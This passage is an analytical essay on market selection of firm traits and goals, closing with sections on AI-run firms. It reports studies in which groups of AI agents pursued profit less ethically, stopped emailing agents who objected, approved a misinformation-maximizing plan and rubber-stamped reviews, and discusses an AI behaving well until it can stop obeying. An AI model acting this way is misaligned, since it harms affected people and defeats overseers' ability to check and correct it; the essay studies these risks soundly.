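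The proof is convincing, but the model leaves out takeovers and rescues, both of which could favour profit maximizers. A raider could buy the cautious bakery for a little more than 94,000, run it for profit and own something worth 200,000. Dutta and Radner accept that takeovers may limit hoarding, depending on how much they cost. A profit-maximizing bakery that has just lost its last reserve is also worth rescuing, since 84,000 of new money would buy payouts worth 200,000. They reply that raising money in distress is expensive, and that if it becomes more expensive each time, investors will eventually let the firm close. Even without takeovers or rescues, the two bakeries' risks differ by only four percentage points over 20 years. The model gives a good reason to expect very old firms to hold more cash than shareholders would like, but other changes in an industry are likely to matter sooner.

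### Do markets reward accurate beliefs?

Owners and managers must rely on their beliefs about the future to maximize a firm's profit, so Friedman's claim also depends on whether competition favours accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that it does when people are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible outcome.

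For example, suppose two equally rich grain merchants bet all their wealth every year on whether the harvest will fail, which it does half the time. Each divides their money between the two outcomes according to how likely they think each one is, and they split the pot in proportion to what each bet on the outcome that occurred. One merchant correctly puts the chance of failure at 50 per cent, and the other puts it at 70. A failed harvest multiplies the accurate merchant's wealth, relative to the other's, by 0.5/0.7, and a good harvest multiplies it by 0.5/0.3. Together, one failed harvest and one good one multiply it by 1.19, a gain of about 9 per cent a year. After 20 years in which half the harvests fail, the accurate merchant is nearly six times as rich as the other. But if the accurate merchant spends a tenth of their wealth every year and the other spends nothing, the inaccurate merchant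 slowly pulls ahead.

Without a market for such bets, the accurate merchant cannot profit from the other's mistake. An owner who overestimates future returns may then save more than a realist and end up richer. Incomplete markets are the normal case for firms, since a bakery, for example, cannot insure against most of what might happen to it. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) adds that selection for accurate beliefs can also fail when total consumption grows too quickly, or when patience and beliefs are correlated.

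Outside finance complicates this further, because the market then selects among investors, and firms grow or shrink with the wealth of those who back them. If every investor foresaw prices correctly, badly run firms would never get funded and there would be nothing to select. In one of Blume and Easley's examples from 2002, a sensible investor expects the prices that would prevail if everybody invested correctly. A misguided investor ignores one good firm, always putting 87.5 per cent of savings into another good firm and the rest into an inferior one that produces a fifth less than the ignored firm from the same inputs. The sensible investor ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than 99.9 per cent of it. Otherwise, their share keeps varying between about 38 and 71 per cent, and the inferior firm never runs out of money. The sensible investor's forecasts are wrong as long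 as the misguided investor affects prices, and the misguided investor's large stake in the good firm can earn the higher return.

Efficient firms can lose even without outside investors. In another of these examples, two efficient firms make different mixtures of two goods, and prices respond strongly to output. Two inefficient firms can survive alongside them, because nothing coordinates how the efficient firms expand. If the efficient firms merged, they would drive the others out. An efficient newcomer that enters alone against the two inefficient firms loses its capital, even if it starts with a lot.

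### What customers and creditors can see

Customers and lenders usually know little about how efficient a firm is, but they notice late deliveries and missing records. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that competition therefore favours reliable and accountable organizations. The lecture notes *Organizational Ecology* define reliability as relative certainty about when a product will arrive and how good it will be, and accountability as the ability to document and reconstruct a sequence of decisions. As an example of accountability, Kelly and Amburgey (1991) describe a health-care provider that can show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. A patient who cannot judge the treatment, or an insurer who was not there, can at least check this.

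Reliability can be worth more than a low price. Suppose a hotel loses 200, on top of its bill, whenever its bread fails to arrive. One bakery charges 100 a day and misses one delivery in ten, so it costs the hotel an average of 120 a day. Another charges 105 and misses one in a hundred, so it costs an average of 107. The hotel should choose the bakery with the higher price, even if that bakery wastes more flour.

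Hannan and Freeman argue that selection favours structural inertia, a persistent resistance to changing an organization's basic features, such as its goals, lines of authority and main technology. Selection favours reliable and accountable organizations, and to be both, an organization has to act consistently over time. This requires standard routines and formal goals, which also make the organization hard to change. Hannan and Freeman therefore treat inertia as a result of selection, whereas Alchian's examples assumed it. Inertia also increases with an organization's age and size.

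Attempts at basic change are dangerous because the firm gives up its old routines before the new ones work, and one change often forces others. For example, suppose a firm has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year. Reorganizing raises this to 15 per cent for one year and lowers it to 4 per cent in every later year. It takes about eleven of those later years before a firm that reorganized is more likely to have survived than one that did not. If conditions change again before then, the firms that did not reorganize will have survived at a higher rate, even though the reorganization was an improvement. The less well managers can foresee the consequences of a change, the greater the advantage of not changing should be.

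The theory is consistent with the American census data, in which factories that stayed open improved a great deal, because a factory can buy better ovens or cut waste without changing its goals or lines of authority. The data show that inertia in basic features leaves plenty of room for smaller improvements.

### Does competition punish honesty?

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer argued that practices such as child labour and corruption can spread because they cut costs, even if business owners are no greedier than other people. Suppose an honest bakery spends 1.00 on each loaf, and a bakery that evades tax, which customers seldom notice, spends 0.90. At a price of 1.20, both survive. If competition pushes the price down to 0.95, the honest bakery loses money and has to cheat or close. Shleifer was more optimistic about the long run, because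 competition also makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

Law can change the outcome in the same example. If the tax evader has a one in five chance of a fine of 0.60 a loaf, evasion costs 0.12 a loaf on average and saves only 0.10. Strong competition then works against cheating. Without enforcement, an honest firm needs either customers who know it is honest and will pay more for that, or a margin large enough to cover the cost of being honest.

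Economists have also tested whether competition makes people behave worse. In one well-known experiment, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they competed in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave mixed results, so *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) used 45 online experiments, each designed by a different research team and each with one competitive and one non-competitive condition. About half the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the rest measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants. The study's organizers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments and their two conditions.

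Competition made behaviour slightly less moral. The effect was 0.085 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147) when the organizers used each team's own analysis, and 0.086 (0.027 to 0.144) when they analysed all the designs in the same way. At this size, a random person from the competitive condition would behave worse than a random person from the other condition about 52 times in 100. The true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated highest showed no clear evidence of any effect.

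This is good evidence that competition does little, on average, to change people's morals during a short online experiment. It is almost no evidence for or against Shleifer's argument, which does not require anyone's morals to change. In the tax example, an industry can become dishonest simply because its honest firms close, but no firm in the experiments could go bankrupt. Testing the argument would require data on whether honest firms fail more often when competition increases.

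### Where each trait wins

The models and experiments support different answers for different markets.

| Trait | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Maximizing profit | Many small rivals, equally patient owners, little risk of ruin or cheap refinancing, and accurate investors |
| Hurting rivals more than oneself | Few rivals, and growth or imitation that depends on rank within the local market |
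| Holding large reserves | Variable earnings, expensive refinancing and costly takeovers, over a long period |
| Accurate beliefs | Markets in which people can bet on most outcomes, and equal patience |
| Reliability, good records and inertia | Customers and lenders who cannot judge efficiency directly, and conditions that change slowly |
| Honesty | Effective enforcement, customers who can recognize honesty and will pay for it, or comfortable margins |

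Some of these traits work best together. If both firms in the town produce 45 units, each loses 500 a year, the amount of its fixed costs, and the firm with the larger reserves will last longer. A cautious firm that has saved for decades can therefore win a price war against a profit maximizer that has paid its spare cash to its shareholders.

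## Does selection give a firm goals of its own?

A bakery that holds back half its earnings year after year seems to want to survive. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, points out that economic theory treats families and firms, like individual people, as maximizers of their own preferences. But "the bakery wants to survive" can mean several things. It may mean only that the bakery behaves as if it had that goal. It may mean that the bakery's routines have the function of keeping it in business, as a heart has the function of pumping blood without wanting to. Or it may mean that the bakery itself has an aim, which its owners and staff might not share.

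### Goals without psychology

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), Debra Satz and John Ferejohn defend talk of as-if goals. They base these goals on a firm's position rather than on anyone's thoughts, as Protevi (2016) explains in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. A baker who would lose the shop after one bad year has to watch costs, whether the motive is greed, pride or duty to the family. An economist can therefore ascribe an interest in profit to anyone in that position without asking them.

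Their best argument is that replacing all the managers in an industry with people of a different temperament would leave the pattern unchanged, because those who did not fit it would lose their positions. A description of what the present managers think would leave this out. Satz and Ferejohn make a similar point about peasants on the edge of starvation, who avoid risk, and about political parties, which are easier to predict than individual voters. They accept that managers have beliefs and desires, but deny that the prediction depends on which ones.

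Ascribing a goal to a firm is justified only as far as the firm is constrained, and Satz and Ferejohn themselves consider the approach "most credible under conditions of scarcity". The island bakery that spent 1.20 on a loaf and sold it for 1.50 could have pursued prestige, leisure or a nephew's career. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, raises the same objection in the case of politicians. They have to win elections, but they may care about other things too, and Elster names a line of French politicians, from Jean Jaurès to Michel Rocard, who plainly did. Likewise, a firm that has to cover its costs need not aim only at profit.

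It is also easy to attribute the goal to the wrong thing. In Alchian's wage example, the trade as a whole responded to higher wages as a cost-cutter would, but neither bakery did. A single bakery fits that description only if it would also change its methods when wages changed. Even a bakery that fits may not really have goals. Biologists treat organisms as if they were agents to help them understand evolved behaviour. According to *Concepts of Agency in Biology (Okasha 2023)*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher Samir Okasha, this leaves open whether the organisms really have the attributes of agents.

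### A pricing rule that nobody remembers adopting

A bakery sets every price by adding 40 per cent to the cost of flour and labour, and nobody knows who chose the figure. If a founder chose it to cover the rent, that intention explains why the rule is there. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* points out that without an intention, a thing's function explains its presence only if something else, such as natural selection, connects the two.

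The market could have supplied it. Suppose that forty years ago the town's bakeries used three different markups. Each bakery spent 1.00 per loaf on flour and labour, and 250 a day on rent and other overheads.

| Markup | Price | Loaves sold a day | Earned above flour and labour | Profit after overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 1,000 | 200 | −50 |
| 40% | 1.40 | 800 | 320 | 70 |
| 60% | 1.60 | 400 | 240 | −10 |

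Only the bakeries that added 40 per cent are still open. A trait's selected-effect function, or what the trait is for, is the past effect that explains why it persists. The function of these bakeries' rule is to cover the overheads without driving customers away. Larry Wright proposed the basic idea in 1973, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there.

Later definitions differ in whether they apply to firms. Buller quotes two in *Etiological Theories*. Karen Neander's refers to genotypes that natural selection favoured among an organism's ancestors, which excludes pricing rules. Ruth Millikan's requires only that an item descend from ancestors with similar traits and that selection at some point favoured those traits for what they did, so a pricing rule that one bakery copies from another could qualify.

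In the example, though, no bakery copied anything, and some lasted longer than others. The philosopher Justin Garson argues that lasting longer is enough to give a trait a function. On his version of the theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that made it spread further, or last longer, than its alternatives in the same population. His example is neurons, which do not reproduce but persist for different lengths of time depending on what they do, and he thinks some social institutions may fit too. If he is right, a routine can acquire a function even if no firm ever copies it.

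A rule can have a function of this kind and fail to perform it. If overheads rise to 350 a day, the rule leaves the bakery 30 short, but its function is still to cover the overheads, just as a failing heart's function is still to pump blood. The function also explains why the rule is common in the town, but not why this particular bakery has it, which is due to some forgotten decision or habit. Garson makes the same point about zebras. Their stripes deter biting flies, which helps explain why zebras in general have stripes, but any one zebra has them because of what it inherited and how it developed.

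Critics object that Garson's version gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson replies that functions require a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Bakeries in one town do this by taking one another's customers, so a pricing rule could have a function there but not among bakeries on separate islands. The critics then gave the example of rocks in a tumbler, which grind one another down, and Garson accepts that one form of this objection requires a substantive revision of his theory. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises the further worry that whole organisms would acquire functions by competing with other species.

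A more practical problem for firms is that a routine can last without doing the firm any good. The pricing rule might be in an old spreadsheet that also runs the payroll, so nobody dared change it, while the staff replaced every rule that was easier to change. On Garson's account, the rule might then have the function of deterring changes to itself. Christopher Boorse raised a similar case against Wright in 1976, in which a hose leaks a gas that knocks out anyone who comes to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but it would be odd to call that its function.

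A routine can also have conflicting functions. Garson accepts this, and his example is the brain's reward system, which may have evolved to pursue food and sex and then acquired the function of pursuing cocaine during a person's life. The pricing rule may have survived in the market because it covers the overheads, and in the office because it saves the clerks from thinking about prices. These functions conflict when the bakery would do better to sell yesterday's bread at half price. So even a complete list of the functions of a firm's routines would not amount to a goal of the firm.

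### Did the market do any selecting?

The history in the table is invented, and a real bakery with the same rule may have no such history. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster argued that societies have no general mechanism like natural selection that would let us infer that a practice persists because of its unnoticed benefits. Anyone who explains a practice by its function therefore has to show that its benefits keep it in place in that particular case. For the 40 per cent rule, a researcher would need to know that other bakeries used other markups, kept to them, and closed because of them. Finding that the rule is profitable isn't enough, since it may have come from a trade association's handbook or a former accountant.

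Elster (2007) describes a case in which someone did specify the links. Eilert Sundt, a Norwegian minister and sociologist, applied Darwin's theory to boats after learning of it in England in 1862. A builder can never make two boats exactly alike, however hard he tries. Seamen notice which one handles better and recommend it as the model for the next. Small accidents of workmanship could thus produce boats that no builder had designed. Here the variation is accidental and the selection deliberate. Elster classifies markets as largely the reverse, since managers choose which rivals to imitate and where to look for improvements, and competition then selects among the results.

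Elster also doubts that competition acts fast enough. The importance of competition depends on how quickly inefficient firms disappear compared with how quickly their surroundings change. If 5 per cent of the remaining badly priced bakeries close each year, half are gone after about 14 years. If the best markup changes every five years, 77 per cent of those bakeries are still open when it first changes. Elster thinks modern firms face unprecedented rates of change, so the successful ones are more likely to be those that anticipate change.

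There is evidence that productive firms outgrow their rivals only slowly, and it mostly supports Elster. But some of what a firm must do to survive hardly changes. Bakeries have had to keep flour dry and pay the miller for centuries, which has given selection plenty of time to remove those that did not. Elster's objection is strong against the claim that selection has tuned this year's markup, but much weaker against the claim that bookkeeping has a function.

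### Selection that never had to happen

Philip Pettit replied to the demand for a history in *Functional Explanation and Virtual Selection* (1996), arguing that selection can explain why a trait is resilient even if selection played no part in producing the trait. Elsewhere he compares this to a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching them. The posts explain why the ball would keep to roughly the same path if something knocked it sideways, though not why it has rolled straight so far.

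Suppose every bakery in town adopted a 40 per cent markup on an accountant's advice, and none has closed because of its prices. Selection did not produce the rule. But if a bakery that cut its markup to 20 per cent would lose money until it restored the old markup or closed, the possibility of selection explains why the rule is hard to change.

Pettit (2000) adds that supporters of rational-choice theory, which explains social patterns by people's self-interested choices, cannot easily reject this. Many of them adopted the theory because, like Elster, they disliked functional explanation. But outside economic life, people mostly act without calculating their interests, and Pettit thinks rational-choice theory can explain such behaviour only by explaining its resilience. A habit may last because people would start to calculate if it seriously harmed their interests.

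This seems a good answer to the objection that selection did not cause the rule, but someone still has to show that the posts are there. If the council would cover the losses of a bakery that charged too little, nothing would push that bakery back towards 40 per cent. Their presence is at least easier to investigate than a forgotten history, because a bakery can change its markup for a few months and see what happens. Pettit's reply also leaves the rule without a selected-effect function, since on Garson's theory a function depends on past selection.

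### When a board disagrees with its members

A bakery doesn't want profit just because it has a function of covering overheads. Peter French, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), looked for a company's aims in its organization instead. He argued that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognizing when a decision counts as the company's. When a bakery's directors vote to open a second shop, under these rules and in line with the bakery's established policy, the company has decided to open it for the company's reasons, even if one director voted to please a friend and another to get home early.

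One could object that French has only relabelled what the directors did. *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives a better reason to distinguish the company's view from its directors' views. A board of three might agree that the bakery should open a second shop if and only if demand will grow and the bank will lend cheaply.

| Director | Will demand grow? | Will the bank lend cheaply? | Open the shop? |
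|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Yes | No | No |
| Ewa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board contradicts itself even though every director is consistent. By majority vote, it holds that each condition is met, that it should open the shop if both are, and that it should not open the shop. If each director were equally likely to answer yes or no to each of the first two questions, a board of three would contradict itself about 9 per cent of the time, and a very large one about 25 per cent.

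Changing how the votes are counted doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following: work for any consistent opinions the members hold, give every member equal weight, settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always produce complete and consistent answers. A board that wants to be consistent has to give up at least one of the other conditions. It could vote only on demand and lending and accept whatever follows, but the bakery would then open a second shop although two of its three directors think it should not.

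List and Pettit conclude that such a group is an agent in its own right, because its view on a question can't be found by simply tallying its members' opinions on it. A sceptic can reply that the directors adopted the procedure and could drop it tomorrow. List and Pettit agree that the group's attitudes depend entirely on its members, but what matters to them is that the procedure keeps the group's judgements consistent as new questions come up, and that the group acts on those judgements. By this standard, a bakery can have goals without having feelings, and it may have no goals if its board keeps contradicting itself, even if it is profitable.

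### Pulling in the same direction

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) holds that an evolved entity must have unity of purpose for us to treat it as an agent, even if its goals are only as-if goals. We can explain a person's actions by their beliefs and desires only if these are reasonably coherent. Similarly, biologists can treat an organism as an agent because its traits generally serve one end, its fitness. Genes and groups meet this condition less readily.

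Firms often meet this condition poorly, as their agency costs show. At East, the bakery where 80 per cent of the staff cooperated, an outsider could predict much of what the staff did by asking what would help East grow. Asking what would help each manager's career would work better at West, where only 20 per cent cooperated. Satz and Ferejohn's approach can therefore fail in a fiercely competitive market if the firm is divided enough.

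Organisms have internal conflicts too, so some office politics in a firm does not by itself rule out its having goals. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether goals are objective fact, anthropomorphic bias or a valuable heuristic. The heuristic reading seems right for as-if goals in firms, and the heuristic becomes less useful as internal conflict rises.

For a firm to pursue a goal of its own, its decisions have to be coherent and its staff have to carry them out, through loyalty, pay or supervision. Unity of purpose and a decision structure don't always go together. An ant colony has a great deal of unity but no central body that makes decisions, while a quarrelsome cooperative may make consistent decisions that its shop managers ignore.

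### A new bakery and an old one

Suppose three bakers open a shop with the written aim of selling cheap bread and breaking even. The market has not yet selected anything about this firm. If the founders consistently make decisions based on that aim and act on them, the bakery will have a goal by List and Pettit's standard within weeks. Its night-shift system may already have a function on Millikan's account, because the founders copied it from a former employer.

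The delivery timetable is harder to classify, because the founders invented it last week. On Garson's theory, it has no function of its own until it has outlasted some alternative. Millikan allows for derived functions, which an item gets from its producer if producing such items is part of the producer's own function. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, notes that even Garson concedes that this might account for new traits. But the timetable's function would then come from the founders' ability to plan, not from the market.

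The opposite case is a cooperative bakery whose charter of 1900 commits it to cheap bread for the poor. Its shops in poor streets lost money and closed one at a time. It now sells bread at 40 per cent above cost, only in prosperous streets, although its members never decided to abandon the poor. Its surviving practices have the function of covering costs. In *The functions of institutions*, Hindriks and Guala (2019) distinguish this kind of function, which explains why an institution persists, from the further function of securing certain values. People can use this second function to redesign the institution. The charter's commitment to cheap bread for the poor is one such value.

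Whether cheap bread is still the cooperative's goal depends on what happens when a director points out that its prices contradict its charter. The charter still guides the firm if the board cuts prices and the managers carry out the decision, but not if the board rereads the charter every year and changes nothing. Even then, profit may not have become the goal. If the board never discusses prices, the cooperative has profitable practices but no goal for them.

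Something similar happened at Intel, where the rule for allocating factory capacity was moving production to logic chips while the official strategy still described a memory company. When top managers gave up the company's main memory business in the mid-1980s, they adopted a direction that the allocation rule had already set.

Selection may also act on the structures firms use to make decisions. A board that takes out a loan for a second shop and then votes against opening it pays interest for nothing. If markets remove enough such firms, the survivors will be better at forming consistent plans, which bears on the claim that AI-run corporations will acquire coherent goals. But as long as a firm covered its costs, this selection would favour the ability to pursue a goal much more than any particular goal. Evolution gave people the ability to plan, and some use it to commit to celibacy. The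 board of a thriving bakery can likewise vote to close it and give the money away. Understanding that decision would require finding out how the board reached it, since the functions of the bakery's routines would not explain it.

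## Would markets select AI-run firms as units?

A bakery's routines drift as its staff come and go, and nobody can copy them exactly. Both facts could change if AI systems managed the firm and did most of its work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued this in 2025 in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines AI systems that can do nearly anything a person can, and predicts that firms made of them will grow, improve and undergo selection faster than any earlier firm. He is only 25 per cent sure that his picture is roughly right.

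### Copying a whole firm

Patel argues that a firm with one excellent AI engineer can run a million copies of it, and can afford to train it in great depth because the cost is spread across the copies. The firm can also copy a whole team that works well together, and copies of one chief executive can replace all the middle managers. A central version of that executive can then absorb what the copies learn. Such a firm can reproduce its culture and know-how along with its staff, which is Patel's answer to Branwen's question about why excellent firms do not clone themselves.

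Better copying would make cumulative selection much easier. If each copy kept 99 per cent of its source's advantage, 96 per cent would remain after four successive copies and 61 per cent after fifty. If each kept 70 per cent, only 24 per cent would remain after four. Better copying would mostly answer Yudkowsky's objection that firms resemble their parents too loosely. It would not answer his point that bankruptcy supplies little information, and customers may take months to show which of two firms is better.

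An owner can copy software exactly, but not a shop's location, lease or regular customers. Patel also expects firms to guard their data and other intellectual property more closely, because these will set them apart once anyone can copy a good worker. A successful design might therefore spread mainly through the growth of the firm that owns it, and less through imitation.

Even an exact copy of a model does not guarantee a stable firm. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that this probably happened because Mona forgot past orders once they fell outside its context window,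 the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The café's purchasing was inconsistent from day to day even though the model stayed the same. An AI-run firm therefore has to preserve its instructions, memories and records, as well as its model, to copy itself or even to stay consistent.

### When rivals rent the same manager

Accurate copying can also remove the differences that selection acts on. In the first example of the Price equation, three bakeries wasted 10, 20 and 30 per cent of their materials, and selection lowered the average by 1.33 percentage points in a year. Suppose instead that all three rent the same AI manager and waste 19, 20 and 21 per cent. If waste affects growth as before, selection lowers the average by only 0.013 points, a hundredth as much.

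No firm would lose customers to its rivals over a fault they all share. If every bakery's manager orders too much flour, the price of bread covers the extra flour. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automated companies, describes countries in which nearly every firm uses the same management software, and others whose governments pay to keep several kinds in use. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but the risk of firms sharing the same software is real if only a few companies can afford to build the best models.

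Firms that rent the same model can still differ in their instructions, data and tools. A good set of instructions can spread from firm to firm almost instantly, like a routine that rivals copy without error. If it spreads because the firms that use it make more money, the market is still selecting instructions through the success or failure of firms, which remain the interactors in Hull's sense.

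A model can also spread for reasons unrelated to its users' profits. Suppose 1,000 firms are split equally between model X and model Y. In one year, 10 per cent of X's users and 5 per cent of Y's users close. This leaves 450 firms using X and 475 using Y, so X's share falls to 48.6 per cent. But if X's vendor cuts its price and a fifth of the surviving Y users switch, X ends the year with 58.9 per cent. Competition among vendors then raises X's share by much more than selection among firms lowers it.

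Andon Labs has begun to sell an agent that could spread in this way. It announced Pion, which is meant to run any company, in September 2026 as a research preview with a waiting list, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If a thousand shops used Pion, one update could change how all of them worked without any shop closing. By Hodgson and Knudsen's test of which things disappear together, Pion would not be part of any of these shops, since it would survive the failure of each one. A shop's own records and customer list would probably disappear with the shop.

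### One firm in every market

Patel also considers the possibility that the first firm to automate everything takes over the whole economy. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because organizing work internally can be cheaper than buying it on the market. If AI workers can coordinate at almost no cost, a firm has less reason to pay another firm's markup and can instead copy its own AI workers to do that firm's work.

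Market selection would stop if only one firm remained, because its growth factor would be the average growth factor and the covariance in the Price equation would be zero however well or badly it was run. Long before that point, there would be fewer independent methods of running a firm to compare. Five hundred shops with the same manager may differ in location, but comparing their profits would reveal little about whether another manager would do better.

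Patel suggests that the conglomerate could imitate a market internally by giving more capital and computing power to its most successful departments. Head office would choose the measure of success, as Levinthal's managers do, and could choose badly. Patel accepts Branwen's view that internal planning needs some outer test, which in a market is profit and loss, and that a firm can grow too large for that test to constrain it. He therefore expects much larger firms but doesn't consider a single one inevitable. In *Looking back from 2041*, the largest companies have the best data on management and are best placed to start new firms, until regulators break them up. Whether AI-run firms remain separate enough for selection to act on them may depend as much on competition law as on technology.

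### Do copies work for the same end?

Patel expects agency problems to vanish inside an AI-run firm, because copies of one mind would all pursue the same plan. In the two-level Price equation, selection within a firm depends on differences among its members, so it would be zero if they were all identical. *From Firms to Computation* extends that equation with separate terms for selection among a firm's people and among its AI agents, and further terms for how the two groups affect each other. It has no data on how large these terms are.

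Experiments with present models suggest that copies can work against each other once they have different jobs. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with groups built from the same model. In ten tasks based on real American enforcement cases, a consultancy of agents with roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern exchanged emails and wrote a business proposal. In one task, the agents had to find ways to raise a regional bank's profits. It was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had raised its profits through discriminatory lending and paid a large legal settlement. In two other tasks, a team of coding agents built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

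The groups achieved more of the business goals than single agents but followed their developer's ethical guidelines less closely. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, but it was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups also found the groups' proposals less ethical.

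Managers divided the work, and an agent with a narrow task, such as financial projections, tended to ignore any concern its instructions did not mention. The agents were not pursuing private ends, unlike a shop manager who hires a nephew. When some agents raised ethical objections, others stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, a coding agent approved a plan that maximized misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

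These groups would serve an owner who wanted only profit better than single agents would, but an owner who also wanted to obey the law could face a large fine. The results therefore support Patel's expectation that AI workers can pursue profit together, but contradict the idea that a group of copies behaves like a single agent.

The ethics gap may shrink as models improve. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale in the consulting tasks and almost disappeared in the sepsis task, but it did not shrink in the news task. Two GPT models showed no general gap, though one of them scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of the consultancy and found that the gap depended little on how the group was organized. If the choice of model matters more than organization in real firms too, much of what the market selects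 will come from the model's vendor rather than the firm.

Patel expects agency problems between AI managers and shareholders to get worse, because the managers would know everything that happened in the firm while shareholders would know as little as they do now. This assumes that shareholders get no better tools, but they could pay AI auditors to read every email and invoice, which no human auditor has time to do. An auditor still has to look for the right things, however, and Shen and colleagues found that reviewing agents tended to run existing tests and approve the work. Patel's worry is reasonable, but how bad the problem gets will depend on how well AI systems can check one another.

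### A company that owns its own computers

If AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish at will, it is hard to know which of them a market or a court should hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving them a boundary through a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Its owners would be people named in a public register, but AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary company, it would be a legal person, and its property would include the computing power its AI managers need to operate.

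The owner of an A-corp gives a secret digital key to an AI manager, and an action counts as the company's only if it is signed with that key or with a permission derived from it. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100 or to read records without changing them. If an agent with a valid permission does harm, the A-corp cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent exceeded its instructions.

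Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would come to behave as if they had coherent goals, even if outsiders didn't know their agents' goals. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so a manager has good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals as it does. If a manager gives twenty helpers full permissions, and each has a 2 per cent chance of pursuing a different goal, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one will misuse the company's assets. Limiting each helper to $100 of spending would cap the total they could waste at $2,000.

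Selection removes A-corps whose managers have poor judgment. When agents with conflicting goals share control, each has reason to spend the assets before the others do. The company runs out of money, can no longer buy computing power and stops operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to be controlled by agents with compatible goals. These companies would respond to fines and damages, because losing assets would hinder whatever they were trying to do.

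This mechanism is plausible but has gaps. An agent that loots one A-corp might move the money to another it controls. The victim would fail and the looter's company would grow, so selection could favour skill at looting as well as at guarding. Coherence also does not make a goal harmless. Arbel and colleagues rely on liability to deter harm, but by default they would limit each owner's loss to the value of the company. Suppose an A-corp with assets of 100 can earn another 50 by taking a 10 per cent risk of causing 10,000 of damage. The expected damage is 1,000, but the company can lose at most 150, an expected loss of 15, so taking the risk is profitable. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues are willing to extend owners' liability if that proves necessary.

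One objection they consider is that the proposal treats AI systems as if they had human desires. They reply that a penalty can work without frightening an agent, as long as the agent acts in ways that tend to achieve a goal and losing resources would make this harder. The reply seems right for agents that plan consistently, but an agent that forgets its orders within a week may not respond to the prospect of a fine next year.

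A more serious objection is that an AI system might behave well until it had enough power to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would hold their wealth where authorities could see and confiscate it, that a legal way to gain resources would make breaking the rules less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend the system they profit from. These arguments are convincing while courts can still enforce a judgment, but the objection is about what happens once they can't. Arbel and colleagues accept that their proposal does not solve the whole problem.

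Successful A-corps might also come to own much of the economy and leave people with little influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that automation will produce great wealth in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds. People would still vote and could bar AI systems from critical industries. These safeguards depend on governments staying independent of the firms they tax, and large firms have long had the money and motive to influence the rules.

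An owner could also close a healthy A-corp by taking out its assets as dividends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an owner might instead let productive AI managers use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. Either way, A-corps would have to satisfy their owners as well as their customers, as most firms do now.

### What the law allows now

Delaware, the leading state for incorporation, requires a corporation's directors to be human, so an AI system cannot sit on the board. A firm can still be AI-run if its directors use AI systems to manage it and follow most of the systems' advice. In *Looking back from 2041*, people in jobs legally reserved for humans increasingly let AI systems do the work.

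A limited liability company, or LLC, offers a more direct route. It protects its owners as a corporation does but lets them set most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that this contract can bind the company to do whatever a piece of software decides. In the most radical version, the founder then withdraws, leaving a company with no members. This step is the most doubtful, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that remains without members unless some exception applies.

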